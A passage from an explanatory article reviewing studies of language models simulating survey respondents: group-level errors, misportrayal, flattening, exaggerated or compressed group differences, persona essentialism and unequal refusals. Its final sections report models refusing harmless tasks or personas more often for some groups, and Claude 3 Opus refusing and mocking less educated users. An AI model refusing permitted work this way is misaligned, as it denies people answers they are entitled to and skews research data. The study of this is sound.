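Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, tested a much wider range of models. They used 30 policy questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, which had more than 17,000 respondents, and had each model predict whether each respondent would support a policy. They then compared predicted support in each party with actual support. The table gives the median error over the 30 questions, in percentage points, for five of the models.

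| Model | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 8.4 | 14.7 | 24.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 10.9 | 20.7 | 19.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.4 | 15.7 | 23.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 11.7 | 11.2 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.0 | 13.6 | 33.3 |

The error was larger for Republicans than for Democrats with every model tested, not only these five. That looks like strong evidence of a consistent skew, at least for models of this generation and these issues.

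But on a second measure in the same study, errors were larger for Democrats than for Republicans in 18 of 27 results. Shor and colleagues combined each person's 30 answers to place that person on a single scale of political opinion, did the same with the model's predictions for that person, and measured the distance between the two positions. For example, GPT-5 mini's median error on levels of support was about 8 points higher for Republicans, but its average squared distance on the political scale was larger for Democrats, at 0.663 against 0.576.

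The first table matters more to a pollster who wants to know how many Republicans support a carbon tariff, while the political scale matters more to a researcher who wants synthetic Democrats with a realistic range of views. Saying only that models "misrepresent Republicans more" leaves out which use is meant.

### People in rare combinations

Supporters of synthetic respondents often suggest using them for groups too small or too hard to reach for an ordinary poll. A national survey of 1,000 Americans may contain only a handful of Black Republicans, for example, while a model can simulate as many as a researcher wants. Shor and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to check how accurate such respondents are.

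| Group | Respondents in the survey | Average error, in points | Questions with the right majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Democrats | 4,652 | 16.5 | 90% |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 20.8 | 90% |
| White independents | 3,803 | 16.5 | 67% |
| Black independents | 514 | 18.9 | 83% |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29.0 | 83% |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 | 50% |

They conclude that models perform substantially worse for less common groups, such as Black Republicans. The last column supports this. The model picked the side that most Black Republicans were on for only 15 of the 30 questions, no better than chance, compared with 25 for White Republicans.

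The average error, however, was slightly smaller for Black Republicans than for White Republicans. Both results are possible if Black Republicans are more evenly divided. A small error can reverse the majority when a group splits 52 to 48, but it takes a large one when the split is 80 to 20. The survey also included only 121 Black Republicans, so its own figures for them are uncertain by up to 9 points in either direction, and it may have the majority wrong on a few close questions.

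The table shows a clearer pattern by race among Democrats, with an error 4.3 points larger for Black Democrats than for White Democrats. Both groups are large enough for sampling error to explain little of that gap. Shor and colleagues also found that models relied heavily on a respondent's party and used other characteristics much less accurately. Models are therefore most likely to be wrong about people whose views don't follow the party line, whether or not those people belong to a rare group. All the figures in this table come from one old model and may not hold for current ones.

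### Does the same group always come off worst?

If models are always least accurate for the same groups, people can plan for it, for instance by interviewing more members of those groups. But if the least accurately represented group changes between questions, a warning about "Republicans" or "older people" is of little use.

Santurkar and colleagues measured how consistently each model matched the same group across topics. They found the group each model matched best overall, such as liberals among the five ideological groups, and then calculated the share of topics on which that group was still the best match. Averaged over characteristics such as ideology, income and religion, this share ranged from 39% to 62%, depending on the model. Random matching among the five ideological groups would give about 20% for ideology. Each model therefore tended to match particular groups best, but the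 best match often changed with the topic. Even the tuned models that were generally closest to liberals were closest to conservatives on religion.

In 2025 Boelaert and colleagues proposed the term "machine bias" for a more extreme version of this. On their account, a model has a strong lean on each topic, but the lean varies by topic and by model, so no social group is consistently favoured. Da Silva and colleagues describe a diagnosis from the same year that would explain this. A model that hardly changes its answers between groups will be most accurate for the group closest to its usual answer, and its error for every other group will depend mainly on that group's distance from that answer.

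The worst-served group can change. Suppose, for example, that a model estimates 60% support for every policy in every group. The figures below give the real support among people with and without a degree.

| Policy | With a degree | Error | Without a degree | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 62% | 2 points | 45% | 15 points |
| Second policy | 78% | 18 points | 61% | 1 point |

A study of the first policy would conclude that the model neglects people without degrees, and a study of the second the opposite, even though the model treats the groups the same way in both cases.

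Ratto's findings fit this account in part. Models distorted groups in different ways, sometimes even when answering the same question for the same group. Results also vary with the prompt. When Shor and colleagues changed only the order of the personal details given to GPT-3.5 Turbo, estimated support for one abortion policy ranged from 21% to 41%.

Other findings are harder to explain as random variation. Ratto still found lower accuracy for disadvantaged groups when averaging over all the questions, where random errors would tend to even out. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) compared model-generated social networks with survey responses on how many Democrats and Republicans people knew. The size and direction of the errors varied between models, but some patterns persisted across models and prompts. For instance, the networks gave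 people who had not finished high school too much contact with Democrats.

### Why reviews of the evidence are divided

Published studies also disagree about how well models represent people. In *Missing the Margins*, Sen, Lutz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 211 papers that had appeared by December 2024. They classified 29% of the papers as concluding that models represent people well, 32% as concluding that they don't, 34% as mixed and 5% as reaching no conclusion.

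Many of the favourable papers didn't look at the groups most likely to be badly served. About 30% didn't break their results down by group. A further 35% didn't say which gender groups they had studied, and 47% didn't say which racial groups. A paper's conclusion also depended on whether it said whom the model was supposed to represent.

| Population the paper studied | Papers | Concluded that models are representative |
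|---|---|---|
| Not defined | 75 | 45% |
| Outside the United States | 39 | 23% |
| United States, stated | 54 | 22% |
| United States, implied | 34 | 14% |
| The whole world | 9 | 11% |

More than half of the favourable conclusions came from papers that named no population. Such papers can't show that a model's answers match those of any particular population, though they may show that the answers are plausible.

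The three categories also combine different kinds of result. Sen and colleagues counted a paper as favourable if it developed a method for reducing bias and found that the method worked, which can happen even if the original model was badly skewed. Only 23% of the papers were about simulating people. The largest share, 43%, were about advice, such as whether a model gives equally good medical or career recommendations to different groups. A model could do that and still be unable to predict how the same groups would answer a poll.

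### What would reconcile the findings

A model can represent one group less accurately on average even though the pattern changes from question to question. Suppose a model's usual answer tends to fall near the national average. Large groups pull that average towards their own views, so a small group with distinctive views will usually be further from it. The model will represent the small group poorly on most questions, but on some it will represent that group more accurately than the majority. This can happen even if the training data contains no hostility to the group.

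Researchers could test this explanation by comparing how much less accurate the survey-average method and the model each are for disadvantaged groups than for others. If the two gaps are about the same size, the model's lower accuracy for disadvantaged groups comes from their distance from the survey average. If the model's gap is clearly larger, the model adds a skew against those groups.

A second test could check whether the skew is predictable by ranking the groups by error on half of a study's topics and seeing whether the ranking holds on the other half, and then whether it holds across models from different companies. The consistency scores from Santurkar and colleagues come close to this, but they cover nine models from before 2023, record only the group each model matches best, and use default answers instead of persona prompts.

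Both tests would need to correct for sampling error in small groups and report more than one measure of error, since Shor and colleagues found opposite results for the two parties with the same models and respondents. Present evidence of a consistent disadvantage is stronger for Black Americans and for people with little education or money than for either political party. Ratto's study provides most of the evidence on education and income, and several separate tests point to larger errors for Black respondents.

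## What goes wrong when a model answers as a member of a group?

A model's answers for a group can be off by 15 points for different reasons. The model may have repeated what outsiders believe about the group, given every member the same opinion, or made the group seem too similar to other groups or too different from them. Each mistake misrepresents the group in a different way, and the size of the error doesn't show which one the model made.

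### Members, outsiders and models

To detect misportrayal, where a model sounds more like outsiders than like a group's members, researchers need answers from both. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, collected them from 3,200 people in the United States. They chose 16 identities:

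- Black, White and Asian people
- women, men and non-binary people
- Black women, Black men, White women and White men
- Baby Boomers, Millennials and members of Generation Z
- people with attention deficit disorders, people with impaired vision and people without disabilities

For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 outsiders imitated a member. The researchers then told four models to speak from the perspective of someone with that identity living in America, and collected 100 answers to each question. The models, all from 2023, were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two small open models, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored.

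Wang and colleagues used nine questions, all answered in free text. One asked what it is like to have a given identity in American society today. Two asked about political topics on which the groups differ, such as immigration or health care. Three asked for subjective work on short texts, such as judging whether a message was offensive. People and models both answered these six. The other three asked for ideas and reactions, and only models answered them, in a separate test.

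To compare the answers, the researchers first removed phrases such as "as a woman". A program then turned each answer into a list of numbers, with similar answers getting similar numbers. For every model answer, they found the closest answer from a group member and the closest from an outsider, then tested whether the outsiders' answers were closer on average by more than chance would explain. They repeated the comparison with five other measures, including overlap in wording and ratings on a five-point scale, because any single measure of text similarity can be misleading.

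The table shows how often the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations. The totals count every combination of model, measure and question.

| Persona | Life in American society | Political topics |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

On political topics, the models also misportrayed members of Generation Z (27 of 48) and women (26 of 48). The tasks with short texts showed no misportrayal, because identity made little difference to anyone's answers.

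When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote of "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border" and of relying on sounds, words and feelings instead. The question was about legal status, border security and family migration, and a person doesn't need good eyesight to have a view on these. The prompt's definition of impaired vision also included colour-blind people, who can see pictures of a border. The answer presents a disability as the source of someone's politics, as an outsider might who knew nothing else about them.

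The result for White people shows that misportrayal can also affect groups that aren't disadvantaged. Wang and colleagues suggest that White people seldom mention their own race because they see it as the norm, so text that mentions it often comes from others. Other people also often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision. The researchers consider misportrayal more harmful for these two groups because others have a history of speaking for them.

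These results need some caution, because members and outsiders often gave answers that did not differ significantly, and a model can be closer to one set of answers without being far from the other. Some participants also seem to have used a chatbot. On the question about life in America, one of the researchers judged that a chatbot had probably written 8 of the 100 imitations of women but none of the women's own answers. For non-binary people, the figures were 6 imitations and 2 of their own answers. A few chatbot-written imitations could make the outsiders look much closer to a model than they were, especially on measures based on the closest human answer. But only two of the six measures are of this kind, so they can't account for all the comparisons that showed misportrayal of non-binary people, which were 16 out of 24.

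### Less variety than real people

All four models also flattened the groups. 100 answers from a model varied less than 100 answers from group members on nearly every measure, whichever identity the prompt named. Answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to fall on only three of the five points on the rating scale. The comparison of ratings is slightly uneven because people rated their own answers while GPT-3.5 rated the models', but the measures of wording and meaning mostly showed less variety in the models' answers too.

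When asked what it is like to be non-binary, the models often described the same hardship, other people ignoring their pronouns. The non-binary participants gave more varied answers. One used both "he" and "they", and another described misconceptions about who "qualifies" as non-binary. This flattening can also hide subgroups, for instance by leaving out how Black women's experiences differ from White women's.

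### What newer models have changed

Wang and colleagues expected these problems to last as long as developers trained models mainly to predict online text, but they made no claim about other kinds of training. Later studies have seldom repeated their comparison with outsiders, though there is plenty of newer evidence on variety and stereotypes.

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) had five later models write self-descriptions for many personas. The self-descriptions for Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas used more words that set the group apart, and varied less in meaning, than those for other racial and ethnic personas. Up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas were not in English, compared with at most 0.8% for any other racial group.

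Adding personal detail hasn't removed the problem. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) summarises 19 experiments in which Peng and colleagues built "digital twins" from rich data about individuals. The twins' answers had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with those of the people they copied, where 1 would be a perfect match. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's did.

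Some newer models can describe a group accurately but lose that accuracy when they answer as one of its members. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) compared three models with a 2022 survey in France, Italy, Poland and Sweden. Young adults in the survey were lonelier than people over 65 in all four countries, contrary to the stereotype of lonely old age. The models answered as individuals of a given age and country, and separately estimated the spread of scores in each age group. The table gives average loneliness in France on a scale from 3 to 9.

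| Source | Ages 18–34 | Ages 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 5.05 | 4.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, answering as a person | 5.43 | 5.19 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, estimating the group | 4.95 | 3.99 |
| Mistral Small 4, answering as a person | 5.09 | 6.02 |
| Mistral Small 4, estimating the group | 4.77 | 4.70 |

GPT-5.6 Terra's estimates of loneliness in France were almost exactly right, but when it answered as older individuals, it overstated their loneliness by more than a point. Its answers as individuals also wrongly made older people the lonelier group in Italy and Poland, and Mistral's did the same in France, Italy and Poland. DeepSeek V4 Flash correctly identified the lonelier age group everywhere but understated loneliness in both groups. Li and colleagues didn't collect outsiders' imitations, so they can't show misportrayal directly, but Terra's and Mistral's errors match what outsiders commonly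 believe about old people.

### Too alike and too different at once

A model can make the members of a group too alike and also make groups too different from each other, because variety within a group and distance between groups are separate, though connected, quantities. Research on flattening finds the first error, and research on stereotyping finds the second. Wang and colleagues found both in the same models, which exaggerated the differences between identities even more than the outsiders did.

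Suppose two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 55% of one group and 45% of the other say yes. Statisticians measure the spread of the answers by their variance, which for a share $p$ of yes answers is $p(1-p)$. Over both groups, half the people say yes, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. It has two parts:

$$\underbrace{0.25}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{0.05^2}_{\text{between groups}} + \underbrace{0.55 \times 0.45}_{\text{within groups}} = 0.0025 + 0.2475$$

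Each group's share differs from the overall share by 0.05. The resulting variance between groups is 1% of the total, so knowing someone's group is almost no help in predicting their answer. The table compares these people with three possible models.

| Answers | Yes, group A | Yes, group B | Yes, overall | Variance within groups | Explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 55% | 45% | 50% | 0.2475 | 1% |
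| Exaggeration and flattening | 95% | 5% | 50% | 0.0475 | 81% |
| Compression | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.2500 | 0% |
| Compression and flattening | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.0475 | 0% |

The model that answers 95% and 5% gets the overall figure exactly right, so a client who checked only that figure would find nothing wrong. But the gap between the groups has grown from 10 points to 90, and nearly everyone within each group now gives the same answer. Exaggerating the differences between groups and flattening the variety within them are the same error here, because the total variance stays at 0.25 as long as the overall share stays at 50%. Any increase in the variance between groups therefore reduces the variance within them by the same amount.

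The model that answers 50% for both groups erases the difference between them but keeps plenty of disagreement within each. Compression can also occur with flattening, as in the last row, but then the overall figure is badly wrong.

On questions with more than two answers, the share of variance explained by group membership can rise even if the gap between group averages stays the same. Suppose two equal groups average 51 and 49 on a scale from 0 to 100, both in a survey and in a model's answers. If the standard deviation within each group is 10 among people and 1 in the model, group membership explains about 1% of the variance among people and 50% in the model. A high share can therefore come from flattening alone, so showing exaggeration also requires measuring the gap.

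### Did the models exaggerate or erase the differences?

*When Synthetic Users Fail* compared how much of the variance in answers was explained by group membership among people and in two Claude and two Llama models. Among Americans, political views explained about 10% of the variance in attitudes to gender roles. In the models' answers, they explained 60% to 69%. On confidence in banks, the figure was about 1.5% among people and as high as 67% in the models. The share of real respondents with "a great deal" of confidence in banks ranged only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories, so anyone relying on the models would have greatly overestimated a small political divide.

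The models also exaggerated the gaps between groups. In Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers, the typical gap between the highest and lowest group was 2.3 times the real one on the General Social Survey and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey. When asked whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, education groups differed by under 5 points in the survey and by 74 points in the model's answers. A company using the model to find the group with the strongest views would have picked the wrong group in half the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. The larger Claude model exaggerated the gaps more than the smaller one.

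Some of the milder exaggeration may be an effect of sample size. The human figures came from thousands of people, but the models' came from about 100 synthetic respondents per question. With 100 people sorted into seven political categories, the categories would explain about 6% of the variance by chance alone. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026), a study of differences between countries, also warns that the extra sampling variation in small synthetic samples tends to increase the measured differences. On the American survey, the median excess in the share of variance explained by group was only 3 to 10 points, depending on the model and prompt, so chance could account for much of it, though not for an excess of 50 points or more.

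*Necessary for What?* appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It tested eleven freely downloadable models on two American surveys, one about economic inequality and one about national identity. Each prompt contained a real respondent's demographic profile and eight of that person's earlier answers. Where two groups of respondents differed by at least 5 points, the median model's difference was about a fifth as large. The study calls this flattening, but it is compression as the table above defines it, because it concerns differences *between* groups.

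The models reproduced 76% of the differences between groups in circumstances such as debts and savings, but only 22% of the differences in attitudes, such as views on the government's responsibilities. For example, Black respondents were 20 points less likely than White respondents to think that the federal government should not make reducing inequality a priority, but seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other.

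The models reversed other differences. Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but in seven models' answers, atheists were more likely to say this. These differences were at least partly predictable. A simple statistical model, trained on other respondents' answers and given the same profiles, recovered more than half the size of the typical difference. Even the best language models, including commercial ones, reproduced only about 60% of the differences in the inequality survey, while the statistical model reproduced 82%.

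### Why the studies disagree

One reason is how the researchers collected the answers. Suppose a model puts a 60% probability on "yes" for a conservative and 40% for a liberal. *Necessary for What?* averaged such probabilities, which gives a gap of 20 points. If each synthetic respondent instead gives the most likely answer, every conservative says yes and every liberal says no, and the gap is 100 points. *Necessary for What?* warns that taking one answer per respondent can turn a common attitude into near-unanimity. But this can't be the whole explanation, because group membership also explained too much of the variation in answers when the models in *When Synthetic Users Fail* stated probabilities.

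When *Necessary for What?* removed the earlier answers from the prompts and left only the profile, the models still reproduced about as many group differences, so those answers don't seem to be the reason either.

The choice of comparisons matters more. *Necessary for What?* looked only at pairs of groups that really differ, so it could not count differences that a model had made up, such as the 74-point gap between education groups. A model can fail both tests if the differences it shows between groups are unrelated to the real ones, as in this hypothetical example.

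| Question | Real lead of group A over group B | Model's lead | Model's lead ÷ real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 40 points | 4 |
| 2 | 10 points | −40 points | −4 |
| 3 | −10 points | 40 points | −4 |
| 4 | −10 points | −40 points | 4 |

The model puts large differences between groups in the wrong places, much as da Silva and colleagues found when they compared the pattern of differences between groups in models and surveys. The gaps are four times too large on every question, which counts as exaggeration, but the median of the last column is 0, which could be mistaken for a sign that the model has erased the differences.

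This explains part of the conflict, but *Necessary for What?* also found true compression. In three out of ten cases, a researcher relying on the models' answers would have concluded that the two groups differed by less than 5 points. When the models showed a clear difference, it was in the wrong direction only about one time in nine. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* also found both errors, with countries appearing too similar under some conditions and too different under another. Ratto's surveys had similarly mixed results for groups within the United States and Canada.

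Another test in *Necessary for What?*, which combined each person's earlier answers with a stranger's demographic profile, suggests a common source for these errors. In the real survey, people with incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 points more likely to hold investments outside their retirement accounts than those earning $30,000 to $50,000. After the swap, the median model showed a 51-point gap when its answers were grouped by the income named in the prompt, but a 2-point gap when they were grouped by the respondent's actual income. The models were answering mainly from the demographic label. That works for investments, because income is a good guide to who holds them. But models exaggerate group differences when they tie a label too closely to an opinion, as with politics and banks, and shrink or reverse those differences when their association is weak or wrong.

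Verasight's digital twins made what looks like a different error, with answers too close to an even split among both Democrats and Republicans. Some of this error may come from how Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, built the twins. It started with census records, which don't include party, and used separate statistical models to predict each twin's party, ideology and 2024 vote. Democratic twins could therefore be conservative or Trump voters more often than real Democrats are.

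Suppose 80% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans support a policy, and one in five synthetic Democrats has a profile that otherwise fits a Republican. Even if GPT-5.4 answered perfectly for every profile, support among synthetic Democrats would fall to 68%. Verasight found no similar shift towards the middle for Black voters, young people or college graduates, so the result for parties shouldn't be generalized to all groups. In an earlier test, the firm had GPT-4o-mini predict answers from the traits of real respondents. On a question about housing rules, that model exaggerated support for both sides, produced almost no "don't know" answers and picked the wrong majority.

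### Does a persona prompt treat identity as fixed?

A persona prompt that produces accurate figures might still be objectionable if it essentialises the group, treating its members as sharing one fixed nature. Wang and colleagues argue that prompting a model with only a group's name presupposes that the group is what matters, which can make differences between groups seem innate.

Some researchers name groups in prompts only to get a wider range of ideas, and Wang and colleagues tested whether this is necessary. Prompts that gave the model a random set of everyday details, a personality type or a star sign produced at least as much variety as prompts that named a race, gender or age group. The demographic prompts also produced caricatures. Asked to comment on a friend's post about moving to a new planet, GPT-4 wrote openings such as "Hey girl!" and "Oh, honey" as a Black woman, and "Hey buddy"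 as a White man.

Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, extend this criticism to every persona that stays the same across situations, however detailed. People have several identities, such as parent, employee and patient, and which one guides their behaviour depends partly on the situation. Harry and Feng used personality scores for 1,667 Reddit users, based on three posts each in different forums. Only about 1% of the variation was between people, and almost all the rest was between posts by the same person. When Claude Haiku 4.5 played fixed personas based on those users, 91% of the variation was between people. Mentioning the forum in the prompt reduced this to 80%.

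They also offer a proof that richer personas can't solve the problem. They divide a person's reaction to a situation into a part typical of people with the same active identity and a part specific to that person. A model with a fixed persona can use only the persona, the situation and random noise. If neither the persona nor the situation contains any information about the person-specific part, the model's output can't be correlated with it, however large the model is.

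The argument depends mainly on this assumption. Harry and Feng accept that the assumption fails if someone builds the persona from a person's own behaviour in many situations. Their alternative design selects the identity that a situation brings out, then has the model act it out. But the selection depends only on the person's stored traits and the situation, so the same limit seems to apply unless those traits already contain the missing information.

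In their test, the alternative lowered the share of variation between people to 29%, much closer to the real 1%, but neither design captured what was distinctive about individuals, with correlations of 0.026 for fixed personas and 0.004 for the alternative. They also tried to reproduce a survey of 829 Black Americans about clinical trial advertisements, in which the effect of one advertising theme depended on trust in the healthcare system. Fixed personas matched the direction of five of six effects, but none after they added one sentence about the theme to the prompt. The alternative matched two.

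The Reddit result may not carry over to opinion surveys. Someone can sound outgoing in one forum and reserved in another but hold the same view on abortion in both. Harry and Feng cite simulated people that Park and colleagues built from two-hour interviews. These simulations matched the real participants' survey answers 83% as consistently as the participants matched their own answers when asked again later. A fixed profile can apparently work fairly well for surveys if it contains enough about the person.

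Defenders of persona prompts can also reply that pollsters sort people by race, religion and age, and publish results for each group. These categories can be crude. *Necessary for What?* points out that its surveys recorded a single religion and the first ethnic origin a person mentioned, although people may hold several identities. But if sorting people were enough to make a method essentialist, most opinion research would be essentialist, including the experiment by Wang and colleagues, who recruited people by identity. *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (2026) accepts that giving a model demographic information is not inherently essentialist, though it warns that fixed profiles can reduce individuals to demographic types.

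The comparison with surveys is fair, but people answering a poll draw on their whole lives, and the pollster sorts their answers by group only afterwards. The poll can therefore show that group explains only 1% of the variation in answers. In a persona prompt, the label comes before the answer and may be the only information the model has about the person. A model could still avoid essentialism by answering 55% and 45% for the two groups in the earlier example, so the objection is stronger against the way current models respond to labels than against persona prompts in principle.

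## When do models decline to answer for a group?

A model that refuses to answer as a Black or Muslim respondent can't caricature that person, but the refusal leaves answers missing from the results. Researchers often delete refusals before they calculate anything, and the OpinionQA score also excludes the "Refused" option. If a model refuses to answer for a group, that group can therefore be missing from a study without lowering the model's score.

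Studies of refusal measure different behaviours under the same name. A model may decline to speak as a member of a group, decline to discuss the group, or turn away a user because of who the user seems to be. Only the first removes synthetic respondents from a survey.

### How unequal refusals change a result

Suppose a company uses a language model to simulate 1,000 survey respondents and asks them whether they support a policy. Every answer the model gives is accurate, but it refuses to answer for some personas much more often than for others.

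| Personas | Number | Real support | Refused | Answers left | "Yes" answers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 30% | 5% | 760 | 228 |
| Group B, with a degree | 100 | 60% | 20% | 80 | 48 |
| Group B, without a degree | 100 | 90% | 80% | 20 | 18 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 39% | 14% | 860 | 294 |

Support among the remaining answers is 34%, when it should be 39%. Group B has shrunk from 20% of the sample to 12%. The company could weight group B's answers back up to 20%, but that would raise the estimate only to 37%, because most of the remaining group B personas have degrees and the remaining personas support the policy less than those the model refused to answer for.

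Something similar happened when Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 guess the race of about 20,000 North Carolina voters from their names. This task differs from answering a survey, but the voters had reported their own race, so the researchers could check Haiku's labels against it. Haiku refused or, more often, answered "Unknown" for 75% of Black voters, 67.5% of White voters, 29.4% of Asian voters and 18.2% of Hispanic voters. Black voters made up 25% of the sample but only 9.7% according to Haiku's labels, partly because it also mislabelled some of them.

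The White voters were on average 4.3 years older than the Black voters. The difference was 10.3 years under Haiku's labels, and 4.4 of the 6 extra years came from leaving some voters unlabeled. Haiku answered "Unknown" disproportionately often for older Black voters, so weighting the remaining voters by race could not have fixed the error. Haiku was still right about 89.3% of the voters it labeled, and researchers would normally look at that figure when choosing a tool.

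Automatic measures of bias can miss a gap in refusals between groups even when the refusals are kept in the data. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on prompts about Americans and North Koreans with a history of mental illness. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts about social situations, such as renting someone a room, and 20 of 60 American ones. On practical requests, such as help with housing, it refused 58 North Korean prompts and 33 American ones. The other two models never refused. The researchers then ran seven automatic measures of bias on all the refusals, and none identified the gap. Several made the North Koreans look better treated than before, because a polite refusal contains no biased language. One measure that counts hurtful words did show a larger gap, but only because its word list includes "can", which it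 found in "can't".

Some of these measures use a language model as a judge, and one such judge occasionally flagged a refusal as unequal service. But it was given one reply at a time, so it couldn't compare refusal rates across nationalities. Kashif and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each group's refusal rate next to the score for completed answers. Refusals also have to be counted carefully. The researchers' original filter missed twenty refusals of North Korean prompts because they contained a curly apostrophe, and leaving them out would have lowered the ratio on practical requests from 1.76 to 1.15. The results also can't distinguish bias from caution about international sanctions, which North Korea may trigger and most nationalities would not.

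### Refusing to speak as a member

In an early comparison, *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) tested 162 personas on seven models, including GPT-4. Because any change of wording can affect how often a model refuses, it also tested 30 versions of the phrase "helpful assistant" as a baseline. In six of the seven models, refusal rates varied more between personas of different sexualities than between those 30 versions. The same was true of race in six models. "Black person" was the most refused racial persona in five models, with an average refusal rate of 9.02%, and "white person" came next at 4.31%.

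Refusal rates depended heavily on the exact label. Google's Gemma 7B refused 28.73% of the time when asked to answer as a "black person" and 3% of the time as an "african-american person". GPT-4 was three times as likely to refuse attitude questions as a "homosexual person" than as a "gay person". The labels in each pair describe much the same people, so concern for those people can't easily explain the differences.

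*'A Woman is More Culturally Knowledgeable than A Man?'* (Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern when four models were asked whether various customs were acceptable in different parts of the world. On the larger of two datasets, Gemma 2 refused 53 times when asked to answer as a transgender man, 42 times as a Black person and 24 times as a White person, while GPT-4o-mini never refused. The dataset contains about 36,000 customs, so these refusals would barely affect an overall result.

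The test by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues was better designed to show how much the persona itself matters, because it also varied the task, the model and the wording. The models had to predict how a person with a given identity would judge a text. On average, the 16 models refused 1.37% of the time when judging whether one sentence followed from another, 5.64% when rating politeness and 14.68% when rating offensiveness. Without two Llama 2 models, the average for offensiveness would be about 5%.

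Some models also refused the offensiveness task often when the prompt named no persona at all:

| Model | No persona | With a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 75.0% | 87.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.4% | 23.5% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 13.2% |

Llama 2 13B mostly refused because of the task, whereas Qwen1.5 32B refused only when a persona was present. Across tasks and models, "black" was the most refused persona, at 14.67%, followed by "white" at 12.34%. Transgender and Muslim personas were refused a little over 8% of the time, and "man" and "able-bodied person" were near the bottom at just over 4%. The high figure for "white" suggests that naming any race is enough to trigger many refusals. The model affected refusals most, then the task, then the persona, and Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that researchers have overestimated the effect of personas.

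An average across models can still hide a severe problem in one of them. In *Behavioral Coherence*, Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2025) asked five models to complete a questionnaire about abortion stigma for 627 personas, built to match the demographics of real patients at American clinics. Four of the models, including GPT-5.4, didn't refuse. Llama 3.1 8B refused for 61.2% of the personas who had not finished high school and 4.2% of those with some college education. It also refused for 75% of the personas whose race was "Other" and 8.1% of the White personas. A researcher who kept only its completed questionnaires would have data mainly from educated White personas. This result is stronger evidence about survey research than the offensiveness ratings are, because the task was an actual survey.

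### Refusing to discuss a group

A model can answer as a group's members but refuse to talk about them, or the reverse. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 with neutral prompts about many groups in English and Swahili. The model refused 169 of the English prompts and none of the Swahili ones. Race and ethnicity accounted for 61.5% of the refusals, and the refusal rate for "Black person" was 17.8%. Google's Gemini refused no prompts in either language. Since the prompts meant the same thing in both languages, GPT-5.2 seems to have reacted to particular English words.

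*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 freely downloadable models and found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts mentioning Jewish people and 11.52% of those mentioning Latinos. In one example, someone wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish, and Llama 3 8B declined to respond on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory.

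Models also protect groups from abuse unequally. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often models refused harmful requests aimed at different groups. Among religions, they most often refused requests targeting Jews or Muslims and least often those targeting Taoists. Among nationalities, refusal rates were among the lowest for Americans, Canadians and the French. In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, Airavata, an Indian model, produced harmful content in reply to 8.99% of hostile prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any combination of group and model.

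### Refusing a user

A model can refuse more often when it is told that the user belongs to a particular group. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested this by putting short descriptions of a user before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of the time when the description was of a foreigner with little education and limited English, compared with 3.61% when there was no description. GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B showed no such increase.

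Claude refused to answer some users' questions that it had often answered correctly for others. It told one user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". When it refused less educated users, the researchers judged 43.74% of its replies to be condescending, patronising or mocking. Withholding the answer is an allocative harm, because the user loses information that others get, and the mockery is a representational harm.

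Race can have a similar effect. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B refused more often to complete short Wikipedia passages when the user had introduced himself as Black. These introductions were artificial, and few people state their race before asking for help with a sentence. But chatbots increasingly remember what users have told them, so mentioning race in an old conversation could have the same effect.

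### Have refusals become rarer?

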